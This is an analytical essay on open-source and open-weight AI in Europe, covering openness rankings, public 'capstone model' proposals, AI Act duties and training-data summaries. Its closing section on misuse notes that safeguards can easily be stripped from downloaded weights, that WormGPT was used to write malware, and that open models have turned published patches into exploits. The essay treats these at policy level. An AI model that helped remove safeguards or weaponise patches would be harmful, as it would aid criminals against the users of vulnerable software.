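The European Open Source AI Index does not list Alia, but it lists Salamandra, which comes from the same public research centre, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC). The two are probably closely related. The centre's *Salamandra Model Card* describes a family that includes a 40-billion-parameter version, and the BSC AI Factory's *Software Library* offers a model of that size called ALIA alongside the smaller Salamandra models. The index's *Salamandra* page says that the centre describes the training data but does not make them readily available. The page also reports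 finding no training code, whereas the centre says that all its training scripts are public.

The most detailed record for Kimi covers K2.5, from January 2026. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* page lists the final weights under a modified MIT licence, lists no training code, and leaves the data entries blank. Moonshot AI announced K3 in July and has since released the weights, a technical report and some of its infrastructure code, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot had not disclosed the training datasets at launch, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

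Sieker and colleagues assigned the levels for OLMo and Alia. The other placements are estimates from the published criteria.

| Model | Training data available to outsiders | Completeness class | Level of publicness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 | Published | I | 5 |
| Alia, judged by Salamandra | Described but not shared | III, or II if the code is complete | 6 |
| Gemma 4 | Public summary | III at most | 1 |
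| Kimi K3 | Undisclosed at launch | III at most, depending on the licence and data card | 1 |

Whether OLMo or Alia ranks higher depends on the scale. OLMo is the better choice for a researcher who wants to trace an answer back to the training text. Alia ranks higher on public control because a public institution built it on its own supercomputer. Judging by Salamandra, though, even a model at the top level of publicness may not let the public see its data. Under the *Public AI* paper's glossary, such a model would be "open" but not "open source".

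Gemma and Kimi fit level 1, which covers open models that companies share, but they probably belong at the bottom of it. Google and Moonshot AI each decide alone what to release next, whereas PyTorch's contributors govern it collectively, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. The four types of data cannot be used to distinguish Gemma from Kimi, because they classify datasets, and outsiders cannot classify data that a developer has not identified.

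None of these scales measures how capable a model is, which the index rates separately. It places Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 3 in its "Latest" performance class, OLMo in "Full" and Salamandra in "Limited". The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks. For now, the most capable of these models come with their weights but not their training data.

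## Benefits, risks and rules for open frontier models

Downloadable weights provide only some of the benefits that Open Future claims for open AI. In an early post on the EU's draft AI Act, Open Future welcomed open models because they bring transparency, reduce the dominance of a few well-resourced companies and help smaller European developers. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a joint position paper from July 2023, made a fuller case. Six organisations signed it: Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, Open Future and LAION, a non-profit that publishes AI datasets. Most of them make or host open models, so they had an interest in the outcome.

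The signatories describe two examples of scrutiny and research that would not have been possible with model weights alone. In the best example of outside scrutiny, a reporter examined why Lensa, an app that turned personal photos into glamorous portraits, produced sexualised images of women. Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion, and LAION had published the dataset behind that model, so the reporter could search it and find specific images that encouraged the behaviour. The other example is Pythia, a set of 16 models that EleutherAI trained on the same data in the same order, saving 154 checkpoints of each. Researchers can use these to study how models come to repeat passages from their training data.

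Releasing weights does more for competition, because a small company can fine-tune an existing model cheaply. But Sieker and colleagues concede in *Public AI* that open models do not eliminate market concentration, and note that developers who build on models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek come to depend on those companies. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn in *Unbundling AI Openness* that technology giants can also use openness to entrench their power.

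### A fully open model near the frontier

Sieker and colleagues want governments to guarantee that at least one fully open model is nearly as capable as the best proprietary systems. They call it a "capstone model" because other developers would build smaller, specialised models on top of it. The model would be permanently open and democratically governed. Of the white paper's four authors, only Tarkowski works for Open Future.

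They also say that public projects should not race commercial laboratories to build the largest models, which would be unrealistic without far more public computing power. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of building a capstone model near the frontier, because such a model can become obsolete within months and staying near the frontier means continually paying to train successors. They hedge by also recommending funding for small models, software and skilled staff, which would keep some value even if the capstone fell behind.

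Companies have since supplied part of what the proposal asks for. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the OSI's definition requires. The case for public money now rests mainly on training data and on having someone other than a company decide what happens to the next version.

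In their January 2026 brief, Tarkowski and Sieker propose a family of European public models instead of a single capstone model. They want the EU to coordinate existing projects such as OpenEuroLLM, Spain's Alia and Germany's Teuken, and to fund general-purpose models alongside smaller specialised ones. Europe had established 19 "AI factories" by late 2025 and planned much larger "gigafactories". Tarkowski and Sieker criticise this investment for lacking a strategy for public AI. They want each gigafactory to serve many users instead of one large customer, to store open datasets and models, and to run models for the public. They also reject an "AI first" approach to deployment, asking governments to start from a public need and to accept that AI is sometimes the wrong solution.

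The emphasis on Europe is newer. In 2025 Sieker, Tarkowski and their co-authors wrote that open source standards should matter more than a model's country of origin, and warned that putting sovereignty first could fragment public AI. The 2026 brief instead calls for "sovereign compute capacity", though it is written for European policymakers.

The European argument gained force in June 2026 when, as Baker recounts, the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national security grounds and persuaded OpenAI to withhold its latest release. It lifted the controls within weeks. A European hospital that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it throughout, wherever the model came from. This is a reason to keep copies of open weights, while the reason to train models in Europe is that foreign developers may stop releasing future versions. Baker notes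 a Reuters report that China might consider limits of its own.

### Who gains from a shared model

The Paradox of Open applies to this plan as well. Sieker and colleagues cite Keller and Tarkowski's essay on the paradox when they warn about companies that take public data, profit from it and give nothing back to the people who created and maintain it. Sharing can also cost the sharer money. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has found that traffic from AI companies' crawlers is becoming a financial burden.

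A publicly funded model would be another shared resource, and the companies with the most computing power and customers could profit from it most. Excluding them would break the freedom to use a model for any purpose, although Tarkowski had accepted, when he criticised Llama 2's licence, that a cap on very large users could protect shared resources. The white paper instead proposes public computing power for open projects and help for public bodies that want to use the model. Large companies would still benefit, but schools and hospitals would have a better chance of benefiting too, which is probably as much as a truly open licence allows.

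### What the AI Act asks of open models

The coalition wrote its July 2023 paper because the European Parliament wanted to impose the same duties on all "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Some of these duties suited a company with a legal department but not a volunteer project, which has no staff to run a quality management system, may not exist for the ten years it would have to keep documents, and cannot measure the energy use of a computing cluster that someone else operates.

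The signatories proposed two tiers of duties. Every foundation model on the market, including open ones, would have to meet baseline duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Stricter duties would apply only to models that companies deployed commercially or that passed a threshold, which the EU's new AI Office would set and review. In an earlier post, Open Future had been more willing to exempt non-commercial open models, provided their developers gave downstream users the information they needed to comply with the law.

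Lawmakers agreed in December 2023 on a tiered system with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", initially defined as those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. In Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), Keller thought this came close to the coalition's proposal, but objected that lawmakers had then added an exemption for open source models. Below the threshold, open developers could avoid documentation duties that proprietary developers had to meet. He thought this would tempt companies to adopt an open licence while violating its spirit, making open washing a way around the law. He wanted to keep the exemption for finished AI systems but drop it for models.

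Keller worked from a leaked compromise text. The final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps the exemption in Article 53 and is clearer about which duties the exemption removes.

| Duty | Proprietary model below the threshold | Open source model below the threshold | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
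| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Keller's objection still holds for the first two rows, but it has little effect on the public because those documents go to the AI Office and business customers. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A proprietary developer may therefore disclose more to regulators than an exempt developer does, but less to the public.

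In Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024), Tarkowski objected to the definition itself because a model could qualify as open source without any release of its training data. The final Act has the same gap. Nobel and colleagues made the same criticism in 2025.

Tarkowski also suggested that lawmakers had taken openness about datasets for granted. This criticism is less fair, because in Recital 104 of the final Act they acknowledged that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. They gave this as a reason to keep the summary duty for open models, though that duty is a weaker remedy than Tarkowski wanted.

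### The training-data summary

That remedy is a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, which every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. According to the European Commission's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*, the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to enforce their rights. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) had drafted a blueprint for it on behalf of Open Future and Mozilla, trying to make the summary useful without exposing trade secrets or personal data.

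The AI Office published its official template in July 2025. It kept the blueprint's categories of data sources and covered every stage of training, but required much less detail. In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Warso gave scraped websites as the clearest example. The blueprint proposed listing the top 5 percent of domains, or 100,000 of them, separately for text, images and video. The template requires the top 10 percent by amount of content, "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". A company could read this as permission to publish one combined list, which might include so many large text sites that no image sources appear.

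Warso also criticised the template for allowing general descriptions of how a developer filtered the data. A company could write only that it used state-of-the-art filters for illegal content. Researchers studying gender bias could not tell from such a summary whether the developer had balanced the data. The late deadlines were another weakness. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the AI Office could not enforce the rule even for new models until August 2026.

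In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed five training data summaries in March 2026. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss public model Apertus, while the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. They found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Small open developers complied before some of the richest companies did, which is good evidence against the claim that the duty is too heavy for open source projects.

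Providers published more summaries as enforcement approached, though most gave outsiders little information. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Many cited Common Crawl without saying which version they used, so outsiders could not check which pages were in it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

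The later count in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models for which the lab could find none. AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Pleias and Apertus got mostly As. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's recent Claude models mostly got a C and a D+. DeepSeek, which releases its weights, got a D+ on both measures for V4, below those closed competitors. OpenAI's own open-weight model, GPT-OSS, is among the 46 models for which AIAL could find no summary.

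These grades support Open Future's insistence on separating fully open projects from open-weight ones, and the gap between Apertus and DeepSeek is too wide for a small change in method to explain. But the grades are not a fully independent test of Open Future's views, because Gahntz co-wrote both the blueprint and AIAL's grading method.

### Misuse of open weights

A company that runs a closed model can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model, but a developer can do none of this to weights that people have already downloaded. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards with minimal effort. Because downloaded weights can't be withdrawn, an open model would have protected a European hospital in June 2026, but criminals can also keep using one.

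Nobel and colleagues give examples of how open models have been misused. Criminals used WormGPT, a system built on EleutherAI's open GPT-J, to write malware and convincing phishing emails. State-backed propagandists gave fake accounts faces generated with StyleGAN, another open model. Open data has risks too. Investigators found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the widely used open training dataset that had helped the Lensa reporter. They could examine it because it was public, but other people had already trained image generators on it.

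None of these cases shows how much harm openness added. The OECD's 2025 paper on AI openness uses the idea of marginal risk to help with this question. The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open models or ordinary tools. Phishing existed long before WormGPT, so WormGPT's existence alone proves little about added harm. But a closed model with the same abilities is less useful to a criminal, because its provider can notice the abuse and cut off access.

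Epoch AI, a research group, combines test results into an index of models' hacking abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the top open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Defenders with access to better closed models can use such a lag to find and repair flaws.

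The lag gives less protection once a security fix is public. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so a model that could not have found the flaw may still exploit it. Faster updates would help whether the attacker's model is open or closed.

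Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, defends a more relaxed view. He had argued that even if the weights of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model, had leaked in April, the result would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". By his account, GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert largely stood by his argument, but admitted that he was nervous about it and is not a security expert. A month without visible change is weak evidence in any case, since attackers have good reasons to hide what they have found.

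By the marginal test, a public European model that only matched the best existing open-weight models would add little risk, because criminals can already download those. A capstone model at the frontier would add more, because it would remove the months in which defenders have better tools than criminals. The risk would therefore grow as the proposal came closer to its goal.

Open Future has several partial answers. Its early post acknowledged that exemptions for open source could create loopholes for malicious actors. The baseline duties it backed in 2023 included risk assessment. Keller also accepted the stricter tier, which requires developers of the most advanced open models to test them and reduce systemic risks. Sieker and colleagues recommend public funding for open safety research and tools, including Inspect, the UK government's software for testing models. Whoever deploys a model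 would be largely responsible for high-risk uses. This works when the deployer is an employer or a hospital that a regulator can identify and fine, but not when it is an anonymous criminal.

A public developer would face a harder decision if testing showed that its finished model was dangerous. None of the recommendations in Open Future's published summary of the January 2026 brief sets a level of ability above which a developer should withhold the weights. The commitment to "permanently open-source" models makes this omission more serious, because a government could not reverse a mistaken release.

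One possible answer is to release the parts of a model separately. Nobel and colleagues argue that policymakers should judge the openness of each component on its own. A public laboratory could publish its documentation and training data first, and hold back the weights until outside experts had tested the model and defenders had used it to find flaws. Researchers could audit the data at once, while few criminals could afford to train the model themselves. But European companies would have to wait for the weights, and at the current pace a delay of even three months would put the model about as far behind the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro is now.
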